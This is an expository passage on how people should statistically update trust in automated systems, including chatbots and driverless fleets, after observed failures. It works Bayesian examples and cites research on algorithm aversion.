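One failure in the next ten uses doubles the estimated failure rate, while one in the next 1,000 uses leaves it unchanged. One failure in the next 10,000 uses should make people think better of the system, because they had expected ten. A news report about a failure normally omits the number of uses, so readers can't tell which of these cases applies. They will overreact if they treat the reported failure like one they have seen among a few uses of their own.

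People who know little about a system should react more strongly to a single failure. If their estimate of a 0.1% failure rate rests on evidence equivalent to only ten uses, it counts as 0.01 failures in 10. One failure in the next ten uses then raises the estimate to 1.01 / 20, or about 5%. This gives some support to Slovic's observation that accidents are more informative in unfamiliar systems.

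A machine's error can also reveal more about other machines than a person's error reveals about other people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fleet's software has a fault that makes its cars enter closed lanes at 10% of construction zones. Without the fault, they do so at 0.01% of zones. Before any test, the expected failure rate is about 0.11%. If the first car fails at the first zone, the chance that the software is faulty rises to

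(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%

The expected failure rate at the next zone is then about 9.1% for every car in the fleet. If instead 1% of human drivers had an equally bad habit, the same failure would justify the same suspicion of that driver, but the expected rate for everyone else would stay at 0.11%. Treating identical copies of a model as alike is therefore sound reasoning rather than prejudice against machines.

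The number of construction zones the fleet has passed still matters when judging whether its cars share a fault. If the fleet had passed 10,000 zones with only one failure, the fault would be almost impossible, because it would have caused about 1,000 failures. We would expect one failure from the sound software.

An error by one company's chatbot is good evidence about another product that runs on the same model, but weaker evidence about a rival's model, though the two models may share training data and methods. The participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments did not know whether the two states' algorithms were related. Some transfer of distrust was reasonable, but without knowing how similar the systems were, nobody could tell whether half a point was too much.

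A justified loss of confidence in a model is a reason to switch only if the alternative is better. The business-school participants were right to expect less of the model, but most of those who had seen it perform then chose a forecaster with larger errors. People may be most likely to do this when the stakes are high. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert.
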